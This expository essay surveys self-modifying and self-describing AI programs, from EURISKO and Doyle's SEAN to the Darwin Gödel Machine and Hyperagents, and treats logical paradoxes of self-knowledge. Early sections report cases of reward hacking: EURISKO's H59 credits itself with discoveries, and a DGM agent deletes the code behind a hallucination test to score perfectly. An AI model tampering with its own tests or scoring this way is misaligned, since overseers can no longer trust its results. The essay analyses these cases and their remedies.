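Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 victory and EURISKO 40%. The program spent about 1,300 hours of computing time on the fleet. About every 12 hours, Lenat examined the results, removed heuristics he considered wrong or undesirable and rewarded those he liked. He said that the program had produced all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them, and that neither he nor the program could have won alone.

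A contributor to the online discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* argued that even 40% was probably too much credit for EURISKO, because Lenat was promoting his software. On this view, Lenat won the tournament himself and used the program to run tedious simulations.

In the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, Lenat said that he had never played Traveller before the tournament and had only talked to people about it, so his victory is unlikely to have come from expertise in the game. But he could still have recognised a good design when the simulator produced one, and he had two chances a day to steer the search. Separating his contribution from EURISKO's would require comparing EURISKO running alone with Lenat using an ordinary simulator. Lenat and EURISKO won together, which is weak evidence that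 a program can improve its own heuristics without help.

### A heuristic that raised its own score

One of the first heuristics EURISKO created, H59, also exploited a loophole in the program's scoring. H59 quickly reached a worth of 999, and Lenat could not understand why at first. Whenever EURISKO made a promising new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO used this list to reward heuristics, so H59 gained credit for discoveries it had not helped make.

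This kind of trick was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code and could have modified any safeguard that Lenat added. He eventually put a small part of the code in a protected "meta-level" that the rest of the program could not change.

Lenat's solution conflicts with Doyle's principle that a program should be able to change every part of itself. H59 is strong evidence against applying that principle to the procedure that scores a program's changes. If a program selects its rules by their scores and can also change how it calculates those scores, it may select rules that raise the scores without doing anything useful. This requires no intention to cheat, since H59's high score was enough to keep it in use.

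Another heuristic proposed deleting every heuristic that EURISKO had created. EURISKO had also created this one, and the problem ended only because the program happened to delete this heuristic early. This was close to the self-deletion that Doyle had worried about.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Interest in self-modifying programs revived with large language models, which can write code. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, an important theoretical model, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. Such proofs are impractical for most real programs, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

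Their system, the DGM, starts with one coding agent, a Python program that uses a language model to read and edit files. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

1. It selects an agent from the archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few new agents.
2. The agent's test records serve as the basis for a proposed improvement to its code.
3. The agent edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement.
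4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. It adds the agent to the archive only if the code runs and the agent can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which tests several programming languages. The improvements came from changes to the program around the language model, while the model stayed the same. The program gained more precise editing tools and began to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The improvements also carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during its search, the original agent solved 19.0% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%.

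Experiments by Zhang and colleagues also support the claim that the agents' changes to themselves mattered. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon slowed. When the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, one bad change made later improvements harder. Two agents in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent performed worse than their parents, so a system that always continued from the current best agent might have abandoned that lineage.

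The archive also protects the system from self-deletion without giving any agent a concern for survival. If an agent damages its ability to edit code, the system discards it and can continue from an earlier one. This works because the agents run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a failed version can do little harm. The archive would offer less protection if the program already controlled something important.

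### Gaming the hallucination test

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to reduce an error in which the language model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool's output, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running the tool. To detect this, they inserted markers whenever the agent really used a tool, then checked whether the model had copied them into its ordinary text. The highest possible score was 2.0.

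One agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another scored 2.0, but it had removed the code that recorded the markers, so the test could no longer detect the errors. The researchers called this "objective hacking". They had hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-modification, which made such hacking less frequent but did not prevent it, because the agents could still change the evidence that the test relied on.

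This closely resembles H59. Both systems kept a change because it raised a score, and the change had interfered with the information the score was based on. The DGM paper also suggests a remedy like Lenat's, an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate the rest and stop it.

### Successors in 2026

The original DGM had fixed procedures for maintaining the archive, choosing agents and generating instructions for improvements. It also depended on agents getting better at modifying themselves as they got better at their task. This is plausible when the task is programming, but an agent that learns to write better poems does not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

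*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built as one editable program, which contains both the part that performs the task and the part that proposes improvements. The agent can therefore change how it looks for improvements. In some runs, it added a lasting memory and a way to track its performance.

They tested the system on predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot:

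| System | Paper review score | Robot reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Improvement procedure kept fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| DGM, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The initial score of zero in paper review makes the gain look larger than it was, because that agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format. The new system's advantage over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant, but it did about as well without anyone having to adapt its improvement procedure. It also did significantly better than the version with a fixed procedure. Procedures it developed on these two tasks helped produce better agents for a third task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems.

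*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes two other approaches. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by the success of its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the more freedom such systems have to change, the harder it becomes to ensure that they keep improving.

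In their paper on hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown unlimited or accelerating self-improvement. The agents in their main experiments could rewrite their procedure for making improvements, but the language model, the tests and the method of selecting agents stayed fixed.

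## Do statements about one's own beliefs lead to contradiction?

A program can harm itself by changing its beliefs, but just describing them can also lead to contradiction. The risk comes from statements about what an agent knows, whether the agent is a person or a program. In 1963, the logician Richard Montague proved that two plausible assumptions about knowledge contradict each other in any language that can describe its own sentences in enough detail. Circular names are harmless because a name only points to a data structure, so SEAN's theory ME can be its own parent.

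Such a contradiction matters most for programs that act on formal proofs, such as those McCarthy and Hayes proposed. In ordinary logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so a program that derived one could prove that any strategy would achieve its goal.

### How a sentence can refer to itself

Let K("A") mean that the agent knows the sentence A. Since "A" is a name, K is an ordinary predicate of first-order logic. To form a sentence that refers to itself, the language must also be able to describe substitution, the replacement of one expression by another. Donald Perlis (1988) argued in *Languages with Self-Reference II* that any program that reasons in everyday language needs this ability. People use it when they remark that a sentence would have been clearer with "John" in place of "Mr. Smith". SEAN needs it too, because virtual copying substitutes new names into existing statements.

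Suppose the language has a function d that works on formulas containing the variable y. Given the name of such a formula, d returns the name of the sentence that results from putting the formula's own name in place of y. For example, d turns the formula "y is short" into the sentence

"y is short" is short

A sentence about itself then takes three steps:

1. Start with the formula ¬K(d(y)), which means that the agent does not know the sentence that d produces from y.
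2. Replace y with the name of this formula. The result is the sentence ¬K(d("¬K(d(y))")), which we can call D.
3. Work out which sentence D is about. The function d takes the formula ¬K(d(y)) and puts the formula's name in place of y, which produces D.

D therefore means that the agent does not know D:

D ↔ ¬K("D")

The symbol ↔ stands for "if and only if". The construction doesn't use a phrase like "this sentence", so a designer cannot prevent it by leaving such phrases out of the language.

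### Montague's theorem

Montague was mainly studying necessity, but his theorem applies equally to knowledge. It makes two assumptions:

- **The truth principle:** K("A") → A, for every sentence A. Whatever the agent knows is true.
- **Necessitation:** if the theory proves A, it also proves K("A"). The agent knows everything that the theory proves.

For a program that reasons about itself, the theory is the program's own set of axioms and conclusions, so necessitation means that the program knows what it has proved. The contradiction follows in seven lines:

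| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D ↔ ¬K("D") | The construction of D |
| 2 | K("D") → D | The truth principle |
| 3 | K("D") → ¬K("D") | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | ¬K("D") | Line 3, since a statement that implies its own denial is false |
| 5 | D | Lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | K("D") | Line 5 and necessitation |
| 7 | Contradiction | Lines 4 and 6 |

Necessitation is a strong assumption, because it requires the agent to know every theorem. However, the proof uses it only once, to get from D to K("D"). It would be enough for the agent to know lines 1 and 2, and whatever follows logically from what it knows. Line 2 is a case of the truth principle, so the agent has to know that its own knowledge is true. It can then work through lines 3 to 5 itself and so come to know D.

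Deriving the paradox requires some assumption about what the agent knows, because the truth principle holds trivially for an agent that knows nothing. Parent (2016) argues in *Montague's Paradox without Necessitation* that the paradox does not depend on necessitation, but any derivation without necessitation needs another way to show that the agent knows something.

### Thomason's theorem

People can believe falsehoods, so the truth principle does not apply to belief. In 1980, Richmond Thomason showed that belief leads to a similar problem. Let B("A") mean that the agent believes A. As Perlis presents the theorem, the agent believes a suitable theory of arithmetic and meets four conditions:

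- If it believes A, it believes that it believes A.
- It believes every sentence of the form B("A") → A, so it believes that its beliefs are true.
- It believes every logically valid sentence.
- If it believes A and also believes A → C, it believes C.

Arithmetic is enough to describe substitution, because numbers can serve as codes for sentences. The agent can therefore form a sentence D that means that it does not believe D. The proof resembles Montague's, but it takes place within the agent's beliefs:

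1. The agent believes D ↔ ¬B("D"), from its knowledge of arithmetic.
2. It believes B("D") → D, because it believes that its beliefs are true.
3. It therefore believes B("D") → ¬B("D"), and so it believes ¬B("D").
4. From this and the equivalence, it believes D.
5. Since it believes D, it believes B("D").
6. It now believes both B("D") and ¬B("D"). Every sentence follows from these, so it believes every sentence.

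An agent that believes both that the road is open and that it is closed has useless beliefs, but an outsider can describe the agent without contradiction.

The most doubtful condition is that the agent believes all its beliefs are true. Most people would admit to having some false beliefs. As Perlis pointed out, they can't give an example, because they would stop believing anything they recognised as false. But a program that gave up this condition altogether could not rely on its own beliefs even where it had good reason to.

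### Treating knowledge as an operator

Montague's remedy was to treat such concepts as operators, as modal logic does. An operator attaches to a sentence itself, as "not" does, rather than to the sentence's name. If KA means "the agent knows A", then KKA means "the agent knows that it knows A". The usual modal languages have no names for sentences and no variables that range over them, so the function d has nothing to apply to and D cannot be constructed. The modal system S5 is consistent even though it includes the truth principle, necessitation and the assumption that the agent knows the logical consequences of what it knows.

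The price is that the agent can't make general statements about beliefs. "John has a false belief" needs a variable that ranges over John's beliefs:

∃x [BELIEVES(John, x) ∧ FALSE(x)]

This would be a serious loss for a program like SEAN, which has to notice whether any of its beliefs conflict.

Operators also complicate ordinary logic. Suppose John believes Bill's telephone number is 277-1265, which is in fact also Kathy's number. Logic normally allows one to replace a term with another that refers to the same thing. Replacing "277-1265" with "Kathy's number" would then imply that John believes Bill and Kathy have the same number, which he may not. Modal logic needs a special rule to prevent this. Quotation avoids the problem because a quoted sentence is a single name, with no separate term inside it to replace.

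Perlis argued that modal logics are consistent only because they usually lack self-reference. To show this, he added an operator for substitution. Sub(P, Q, A) is equivalent to the sentence that results from replacing A with Q in P, everywhere except in the last place where A occurs. Now take any sentence P and form

Sub(¬Sub(P, P, P), ¬Sub(P, P, P), P)

This is an instruction to take ¬Sub(P, P, P) and replace its first two Ps with ¬Sub(P, P, P). The result is

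¬Sub(¬Sub(P, P, P), ¬Sub(P, P, P), P)

which is the original sentence with "not" in front. The original sentence is therefore equivalent to its own denial.

This argument depends on an operator that both forms a new sentence and asserts it, so it is a version of the Liar paradox ("this sentence is false") and doesn't mention knowledge. Another of Perlis's results bears more directly on Montague's remedy. He kept knowledge as an operator but added names for sentences and a weak truth predicate that causes no contradiction on its own. The language can then form a sentence meaning "the agent does not know that this sentence is true", and Montague's proof applies again. A designer who wants a program to discuss whether its beliefs are true therefore gains little by making knowledge an operator. Grim (1993) likewise called the received view, that operators avoid the paradox and predicates do not,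 "seriously incomplete".

### A hierarchy of languages

Bertrand Russell and Alfred Tarski avoided similar paradoxes by dividing language into levels. A knowledge predicate at one level applies only to sentences from lower levels. These rules exclude D because it would need a predicate that applies to a sentence containing that same predicate.

Doyle had already objected in 1978 that knowledge stated at one level is hard to reach from another. Perlis added in *Languages with Self-Reference I*, three years before his paper on modal logic, that some ordinary statements do not fit at any level. Someone who thinks that John has a false belief usually doesn't know the level of that belief. The statement would have to become an endless list: John has a false belief at level 1, or at level 2, and so on. Perlis noted that nobody could finish asking a program whether such a statement was true.

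People can also make statements about each other's statements. In one of Perlis's examples, Bill tells Sue that whatever John told her about him is a lie. John had told her that she could trust what Bill says. Bill's statement has to be at a higher level than John's because it is about John's, but John's has to be at a higher level than Bill's for the same reason. Bill cannot know when he speaks that his remark will cause a problem, since John might have said only that Bill has a lisp.

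Such statements can also be useful. Perlis invented a puzzle about a land where humans always tell the truth. A psychologist questions two suspects, Id and Od. Id says, "We both always tell only the truth", and Od replies, "That's not true." If Id's statement were true, Od's would be true too, which would make Id's false. So Id's statement is not true, and Id is not human. This reasoning involves no paradox, but a hierarchy would not allow the two statements it depends on.

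### Restricting the axioms to safe sentences

In 1986, Jim des Rivières, who had worked on 3-Lisp, and Hector Levesque kept knowledge as a predicate but limited the axioms about knowledge to sentences that have a counterpart in modal logic. D has no such counterpart. The agent can still write D down, but the truth principle no longer gives K("D") → D, so Montague's proof stops at line 2.

This shows that predicates as such do not cause the contradiction. However, the restriction removes the principles of knowledge for many harmless sentences as well as for D. For example, "John has a false belief", like D, has no counterpart in ordinary modal logic, so the program can state it, but the axioms do not cover what follows from knowing it. The restricted predicate is therefore about as safe as a modal operator, but the reasoning it guarantees is also about as limited.

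### A weaker account of truth

Perlis wanted to keep one language with full self-reference, so he changed the account of truth instead. The obvious account is that True("A") ↔ A for every sentence A. Tarski proved that this is inconsistent because of the Liar sentence, L, which means that L is not true:

L ↔ ¬True("L")

Perlis replaced the obvious account with

True("A") ↔ A*

To form A*, one moves each "not" as far into A as it will go, then replaces every ¬True("C") with True("¬C"). If A does not mention truth, A* is A, so the new account gives the usual result. It also handles many sentences that mention truth. For example, True("¬True('1 = 2')") becomes True("¬(1 = 2)"), which becomes ¬(1 = 2).

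For the Liar, the rule is circular, since True("L") is equivalent to True("¬L"), which is equivalent to True("L"). Perlis took his approach to such cases from Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which a sentence counts as true only if it traces back to sentences that do not mention truth. The technique of moving "not" inside came from Paul Gilmore's work on set theory.

To prove that the new account is consistent, Perlis built up the set of true sentences in stages:

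1. At the start, the predicate True applies to nothing.
2. At each stage, True("A") is added if A* held at the stage before. "2 + 2 = 4" becomes True first, then the sentence that "2 + 2 = 4" is True, and so on.
3. Nothing ever has to come out of the set, because A* contains no expression of the form ¬True("C") that a later addition could make false.
4. Since the language has a limited stock of sentences, the set eventually stops growing. At that point, True("A") ↔ A* holds for every A.

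L never enters the set. The theory therefore proves that L is not True, which is what L means, so it also proves L. For the statements of Bill and John, it proves only that neither is True. The drawback is that a program can prove a sentence and also prove that the sentence is not True. Perlis considered this a minor inconvenience, because such sentences are rare in ordinary conversation.

In his 1988 paper, Perlis applied the same idea to knowledge. An agent believes a sentence if it can prove it, and knows the sentence if it believes it and the sentence is True in the new sense. Montague's proof then fails at the last step. The theory proves D, so the agent believes D. But D means that the agent does not know D, so it follows only that D is not True. The agent has to accept that it does not know something it has proved. No single concept obeys both the truth principle, which applies to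 knowledge, and necessitation, which applies to belief.

### Letting beliefs change over time

Perlis thought part of the trouble came from describing an agent's beliefs as fixed. Suppose an agent has exactly two beliefs and notices this. If it adds the belief that it has exactly two, it now has three, and the new belief is false. The belief that it has at least two would have remained true. An agent's accurate description of itself may therefore describe the agent as it was before it adopted the description.

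A program could include times in statements about its knowledge. Let D₅ be the statement that the program does not know D₅ at step 5. If the program proves D₅ at step 8, it knows D₅ from then on, which is consistent with not having known it at step 5.

But adding times is not enough by itself. If the agent assumes from the start that whatever it will know at step 5 will be true, it can prove D₅ before step 5 by Montague's argument. Unless it forgets the proof, it will know D₅ at step 5, which contradicts D₅. The agent can safely assume that its past knowledge was true, but not that all its future knowledge will be. SEAN would also have to record times, which its justifications do not include.

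Perlis had worked with Jennifer Drapkin on logics that treat reasoning as a series of steps, but in his 1988 paper he looked for a single theory of belief that would stay correct as the agent learned more. Martin Löb's theorem prevents such a theory from defining belief as what the agent can prove. If B("A") means that the agent can prove A, a consistent agent can prove B("A") → A only when it can prove A, so it cannot prove that it does not believe 0 = 1.

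Löb's theorem rules out a common kind of reasoning. In an example Perlis took from Robert Moore, a person concludes that he has no elder brother because he would know if he had one. The conclusion depends on the premise that he does not believe he has an elder brother, and the theorem prevents the agent from proving any premise of that form.

Perlis showed that an agent can consistently accept statements such as "if I have an elder brother, I believe that I do" and "if I believe that I have an elder brother, I do". His proof covers only beliefs that do not themselves mention belief, so it excludes the agent's beliefs about its own beliefs. This restriction makes the result close to a hierarchy with two levels. Perlis left open how many such statements an agent could accept if it also had to believe "I believe S" for exactly the sentences S that it proved.

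### A belief supported by its own absence

SEAN does not have to prove that it lacks a belief, because the Reason Maintenance System (RMS) can check whether the node for that belief is *out*. This check leads back to D in a different form, although it seems to avoid Löb's theorem.

Perlis called an agent "fully introspective" if it can always tell whether it believes a sentence. He proved that such an agent is inconsistent if it can form a sentence D that means "I do not believe D." If the agent believes D, it also believes that it believes D, which contradicts D. If it does not believe D, it believes that it does not, which is what D means, so it believes D after all.

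In RMS, the step from not believing D to believing D becomes a justification for the node D:

(SL (D))

The inlist is empty and D is in its own outlist, so D is *in* exactly when it is *out*. Doyle called this an unsatisfiable circularity. It can also involve more than one node. If F is justified by G being *out*, and G is justified by F being *in*, then F can be neither *in* nor *out*.

If RMS removed one of the justifications, the loop would disappear, but SEAN would then have changed its beliefs without a reason. Doyle wanted every change of belief to have one. His solution was to make each justification open to defeat, as in the example of the scheduling program. With REASON as the node for the justification itself, the justifications become:

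- for D, (SL (REASON) (D))
- for REASON, (SL (DEFEATED))

Doyle wrote that unsatisfiable circularities therefore "never arise", but this goes too far. As long as DEFEATED has no justification, it is *out*, so REASON is *in* and D has the same problem as before. The loop disappears only after the program has found a reason to defeat the inference:

| | DEFEATED | REASON | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program defeats the inference | out | in | No consistent status |
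| After the program defeats the inference | in | out | out |

The program's reason for defeating the inference has to remain true after the inference is defeated. If the reason is that there is currently a paradox, defeating the inference removes both the paradox and the reason, and the paradox returns. The program can instead use, for example, the fact that this inference would lead to a paradox if the program made it.

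Under one of Doyle's sample policies, SEAN looks for a way to make such a loop satisfiable. The simplest way is to reject the last inference before the paradox and ignore it, "as when one laughs upon being told Russell's paradox". Russell's paradox concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself exactly when it is not. Perlis imagined Sue reacting to Bill and John in much the same way. She would smile at the paradox, decide that Bill wrongly thinks John dislikes him, and not worry about which statement was true.

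Sometimes the last inference is a mistake. In Doyle's example, a student learns that there are far more irrational numbers than rational ones. The student also learns that there is a rational number between any two irrationals and an irrational between any two rationals, and infers that there cannot be more of one kind than the other. The facts the student learned are all true, so the student should give up the inference.

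The reasoning about D contains no such error. Each step is reasonable on its own, and the program gives up the last one only because it leads to a contradiction. Doyle acknowledged that rejecting the final step makes little progress unless the program also examines the reasons behind the earlier ones. After SEAN rejects the inference, D is *out*, meaning that SEAN does not believe it. D is therefore true, and SEAN has avoided the contradiction by failing to believe something true about itself.

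### Which designs do the theorems threaten?

A program is most at risk of contradiction if it reasons about its own knowledge in ordinary logic, assumes that everything it knows is true, and never withdraws a conclusion. If its language can also describe substitution, its axioms are inconsistent even if it never constructs D. A limited search might not find the contradiction for years, but the designer could no longer treat the program's proofs as evidence that a plan will work.

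Weyhrauch's FOL avoids this because its reflection principles, which lead from w to THEOREM("w") and back, are rules for using finished proofs. They do not give any theory the general statement THEOREM("w") → w, which Montague's proof needs in line 2. Even a theory that applied both rules to itself could be consistent, as long as it never applied them to a formula it had only assumed for the sake of argument. It could not then prove D, which would resemble the unprovable sentence in Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, so FOL avoids the contradiction by being incomplete.

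The theorems do not apply to 3-Lisp, because its description of itself contains no statements about knowledge or belief. The closest equivalent to D in 3-Lisp would be a procedure that works out its own return value and then returns something else. To work out that value, the procedure would have to run itself, so it would never finish.

SEAN has counterparts of the risky assumptions. From BELIEF(R1), it infers the contents of R1, much as the truth principle goes from K("A") to A, and it can form beliefs about what it believes. But it treats the contents as assumptions it can cancel. It also draws only the inferences it decides to draw, while Thomason's agent believes everything because it draws every possible one. If SEAN believed both B("D") and ¬B("D"), it would have to deal with two conflicting nodes but could leave its other beliefs unchanged. Doyle thought that a program had to be able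 to reason sensibly with inconsistent beliefs in order to work out how to remove the inconsistency.

This protection depends on SEAN's policies for revising beliefs, not on a proof that its beliefs are consistent. The existing RMS chose its revisions at random, so when a loop ran through several beliefs, it could remove a sound inference and leave the one that caused the problem.

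## Which self-describing programs were built, and what did they achieve?

Nobody knows how well SEAN's policies would have dealt with such loops, because Doyle never finished the program. He wrote its parts in Lisp for the MIT Lisp Machines, and in 1980 they were in this state:

| Part | State in 1980 |
|---|---|
| SDL | Several partial versions; FOL, the system it extends, was working |
| Reason Maintenance System | Incomplete and not fully tested; many programs used its predecessor, the TMS |
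| Interpreter | Several simplified versions, which ran on small problems |
| Deliberation | A first version, which ran only as part of the interpreter |
| Deliberate self-change | Some techniques tested and others not; some belonged to other researchers' programs, such as HACKER |

Doyle attributed the gaps to a lack of time, his confusion about how to build the databases, and inadequate computers. Even on "absolutely trivial" problems, some of his test programs used fifteen minutes of processor time, which took hours of real time, and filled the entire address space of MIT's KA-10 computer. The Lisp Machines had more room but soon spent most of their time moving data to and from disk. Debugging was nearly impossible because each new error took several hours to appear and Doyle had to restart the program after every correction. He expected that testing a program like SEAN would require machines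 a thousand times larger, which he thought might be affordable within ten years.

### Did the overhead pay for itself?

Doyle answered worries that SEAN needed a hundred times as much space by arguing that "it is too expensive *not* to record and use this information", because the computation blind search needs grows exponentially.

Doyle's own test runs do not settle whether this reply is right. He wrote that the programs made only the inferences they needed and wasted nothing on search, so the slow runs measured only the overhead, which was large. The thesis does not report the experiment needed to test the reply, which would run programs with and without the records on problems of increasing size and compare how their running times grew.

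The reply also concerns time, but Doyle's programs ran out of memory. A backtracking search can take exponential time but needs very little memory, because it discards each path that fails. Although two options at each of 30 steps give about a billion paths, the program stores only the 30 choices on its current path. A program that records its reasons needs more memory with every inference. Suppose it solves the same problem in 30,000 inferences and stores 100 words of data for each. It would need three million words, but the KA-10 could address only 262,144. The program would stop partway through a problem that the blind search would eventually finish. Doyle's argument therefore depends on large memories, as he recognised when he asked for bigger machines.

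In de Kleer's puzzle, recording dependencies avoided more than half of the slow computations, which supports part of the reply, but that count excludes the work of keeping the records. Davis could not supply the missing evidence either, because MYCIN was too small to need his meta-rules.

Davis pointed out that reasoning about control has benefits other than speed. A robot can take only one course of action and often cannot undo it, so exploring the wrong one quickly doesn't help. A teaching program that asked every relevant question in no particular order would seem unintelligent however fast it ran, and its users would be willing to wait a few seconds for a better question. Comparing running times would not measure these benefits.

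### The plan for a program at Stanford

Doyle's next project was also more theory than programming. In June 1980, the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Modelling Deliberation, Action and Introspection* requested $62,055 from the US defence research agency DARPA, including $2,002 for computing, so that Doyle could work with McCarthy for thirteen months. The proposal described the work as mainly conceptual, partly because the ideas needed more theory and partly because Stanford's computers might not have enough memory for programs that recorded their own reasoning. Under the proposal, by the end of 1981 the two men would "have planned" a system that could reason about its own actions and thoughts and argue with itself.

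They wanted to combine two kinds of non-monotonic conclusion. Doyle had studied defaults, such as the assumption about the Wednesday meeting, and McCarthy had studied the assumption that the known objects of some kind are the only ones. For example, someone who knows that a boat has a leak and no oars may conclude that nothing else is wrong with it. A counterargument might be that the rudder is broken too, and the reply might be a plan for fixing the rudder.

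Doyle's papers of 1983 and 1988 developed the theory further but did not present a finished SEAN. Hardware limits prevented him from testing the design in 1980, but they don't explain why it remained untested later, since by the mid-2000s ordinary personal computers had a thousand times the memory of the KA-10.

### TEIRESIAS and its models of rules

Davis had built TEIRESIAS by 1976. It helped medical experts find and correct errors in MYCIN's rules, and for this it needed descriptions of the rules and of the data structures that held them. Davis and Buchanan, in *Meta-Level Knowledge*, listed four kinds of description:

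- Rule models summarise what the existing rules on a topic usually contain.
- Schemata describe data structures, including what information each one needs and which other structures have to change with it.
- Function templates give the order and type of the items in part of a rule, so that the program can take the rule apart.
- Meta-rules give advice on which rules to try first or leave out.

TEIRESIAS built the rule models itself by counting which conditions tended to occur together. Davis and Buchanan explained their use with an example about investment advice, which they made by replacing the medical terms in a real session:

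1. An expert finds that the program lacks a rule about where a client should invest. TEIRESIAS retrieves its model of the rules on this topic, which it has built from six existing rules.
2. The expert types a new rule in English. If the client's tax bracket is 50% and the client follows market trends carefully, there is evidence of strength 0.8 for investing in high technology.
3. TEIRESIAS misreads the condition about market trends. Its version requires that the market has been rising and that the client manages his assets carefully. The expert corrects this with an editor.
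4. TEIRESIAS compares the corrected rule with its model. Most rules that mention the tax bracket and how closely the client follows the market also mention the client's investment experience, so it offers to add a condition about experience.
5. The expert agrees. TEIRESIAS suggests the condition that the client has a moderate amount of experience, because this is true of the client in the current case.
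6. After adding the rule, TEIRESIAS recalculates the model.

Davis and Buchanan acknowledged that the suggested condition may be too narrow. A rule model also represents what the rules have in common, whether or not it is correct, so TEIRESIAS would query a rule even if it was right to omit experience. Davis and Buchanan saw recalculating the model as a strength, because a model built from more rules should be more reliable. But if experts accept suggestions too readily, each accepted condition also strengthens the pattern that led TEIRESIAS to suggest it.

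TEIRESIAS used schemata to guide a similar dialogue about new facts. When an expert mentioned a company the program had no record of, it used the schema for stocks to ask where the company's shares were traded and how risky they were. It rejected "AMEX", the name of a stock exchange, as an answer to the question about risk. It then asked which of four lists of stocks the company belonged on, so the expert did not have to remember that these lists existed.

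The meta-rules also relied on the program's ability to examine its own rules. For a pelvic abscess, one meta-rule puts rules that mention one family of bacteria before rules that mention another. It identifies those rules by their content, so the program searches for matches each time it applies the meta-rule. If it had listed the rules by name, someone would have had to check the list after every edit to the rules.

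*Knowledge Engineering*, a later account of the MYCIN project, judged TEIRESIAS a highly successful experiment. It also reported that the specialists who worked on MYCIN never used the whole program routinely. Much of TEIRESIAS became part of EMYCIN, where it helped people build other programs.

TEIRESIAS could describe only what MYCIN's rules contained. According to *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, these rules linked findings directly to hypotheses and omitted the disease models that justified the links. The program could therefore show a doctor which rule it had used but not why the rule was medically sound.

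### Cassie's propositions about itself

TEIRESIAS described rules and data structures, but it had no representation of itself as an individual that believes things and acts. Stuart Shapiro and his colleagues at the University at Buffalo gave their agent, Cassie, such a representation. Cassie stores its beliefs as linked nodes in a semantic network called SNePS. Each proposition has its own node, so one proposition can be about another, much as BELIEF(R1) in SEAN is about the description R1.

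One of the nodes stands for Cassie, and Cassie uses the word "I" for that node when producing English. Versions of Cassie that act add a proposition to the network after each action, stating that Cassie has performed it. Cassie can then answer questions about what it has done the same way it answers questions about other people. These propositions resemble SEAN's realization records and show that an agent can keep a usable history of its actions in the same language as its other beliefs. But answering questions about past actions is easier than using the history to decide how to reason, which was Doyle's main aim.

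### The Procedural Reasoning System

The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) came closer to this aim. Michael Georgeff and his colleagues developed it in the 1980s at SRI International, a research institute in California, for robots and other machines that have to respond to events as they happen. Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, described a program that represents its own beliefs, desires and intentions and can change them. Its parts correspond roughly to SEAN's:

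| Part of PRS | Closest part of SEAN |
|---|---|
| A database of beliefs in first-order logic | The beliefs in ME |
| Goals | Desires, and the aims of intentions |
| "Knowledge areas", which are plans with conditions for using them | Plans and method statements |
| The intention structure, which holds the adopted plans and their order | Intentions and the order between them |
| Metalevel plans, which deal with the program's own beliefs, goals and intentions | Policies and MACRO-TORPID |

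PRS uses the same notation for the world and for itself. The expression (! p) stands for making p true, (? p) for testing whether p is true, and (# p) for keeping p true. The goal of closing a valve is written (! p), where p states that the valve is closed. The goal (! (belief p)) is to add p to the program's own database, and the statement (goal g) is true when g is one of the program's current goals. A metalevel plan can therefore have the same structure as a plan for operating valves.

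If metalevel plans choose between ordinary plans, something must also choose between metalevel plans. Georgeff and Ingrand (1989), in *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System*, solved this by giving the PRS interpreter a quick built-in way to make every choice. For example, it normally starts work on a new intention at once. A metalevel plan overrides the built-in choice only when the plan's own conditions hold. SEAN's careful interpreter, TORPID, by contrast, deliberates about each choice, even when there is only one option. A designer can make PRS more cautious or bolder by writing metalevel plans that apply more or less often.

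Georgeff and Ingrand also calculated how long PRS can take to notice an event. The program checks for new events after each primitive action. Suppose that:

- p is the longest time that a primitive action can take,
- n is the largest number of events that can occur per second, and
- t is the longest time that PRS needs to find the plans that apply to one event.

If one cycle of the interpreter lasts Δ seconds, up to nΔ events occur during the cycle, and finding plans for them takes ntΔ seconds. The longest possible cycle is therefore

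Δ = p + ntΔ

which gives

Δ = p / (1 − nt)

as long as nt is less than 1. With p = 0.1 seconds, t = 0.01 seconds and 20 events per second, PRS would notice every event within 0.125 seconds. If nt is 1 or more, events can arrive faster than the program can process them.

The calculation works only because PRS finds plans by matching their conditions directly against its beliefs and goals, without further inference. It may therefore miss a plan whose relevance is not obvious. SEAN was supposed to use its full reasoning ability in such cases, which could take any length of time. PRS leaves longer reasoning to metalevel plans, which it can interrupt. The limit also covers only the time PRS takes to notice an event. How soon it then acts depends on its metalevel plans, which the designer has to analyse separately.

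### PRS on a robot and on the Space Shuttle

Georgeff and Lansky tested PRS on Flakey, a mobile robot at SRI that played the part of an astronaut's assistant on a space station. Flakey planned a route to another room, drove there along the corridors, avoided obstacles and stopped when something blocked its path completely. When a person at a keyboard reported a fault in one of the station's jets, PRS interrupted the journey to diagnose it.

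The larger test involved the Reaction Control System of NASA's Space Shuttle, a set of small jets that turn the spacecraft. *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning* describes how Georgeff and Ingrand gave PRS the procedures that astronauts followed when something went wrong, and connected it to a simulator. They ran two copies of PRS that exchanged messages, one handling the sensors and valves and the other handling the procedures from the shuttle's manuals.

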